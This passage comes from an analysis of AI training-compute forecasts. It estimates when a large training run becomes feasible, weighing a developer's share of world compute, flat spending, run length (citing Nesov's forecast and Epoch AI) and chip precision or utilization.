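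On those figures, 5 percent of the world total is roughly all the compute that one of the two companies used for research. In the base case, a developer would therefore have to give up nearly all other research for six months, unless its share of the world total grew. The starting run used only about 1 percent, and that share gives a date of 2031.

Flat spending delays the run by only about a year in this calculation, much less than Nesov's argument might suggest. This calculation assumes a developer can combine new chips with those from earlier years, while Nesov assumes a fixed budget for each training system. Older chips add capacity but use more electricity and are harder to combine efficiently, so the real delay would probably be longer.

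Run length matters more in the 2026 update to Nesov's forecast. In that update, the 2029 run uses 8×10^28 FLOP over three months. Running the same machines for six months would give 1.6×10^29 FLOP, enough to complete the target run about a year or two earlier than the forecast implies. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the longest runs could last a year by around 2029, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036.

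Technical uncertainties have smaller effects on the date. In the base case, halving the number of chips the run needs, for example by training at 4-bit precision, would bring the run forward by ten months. Doubling the number of chips needed, through poor utilization, would delay it by the same amount.
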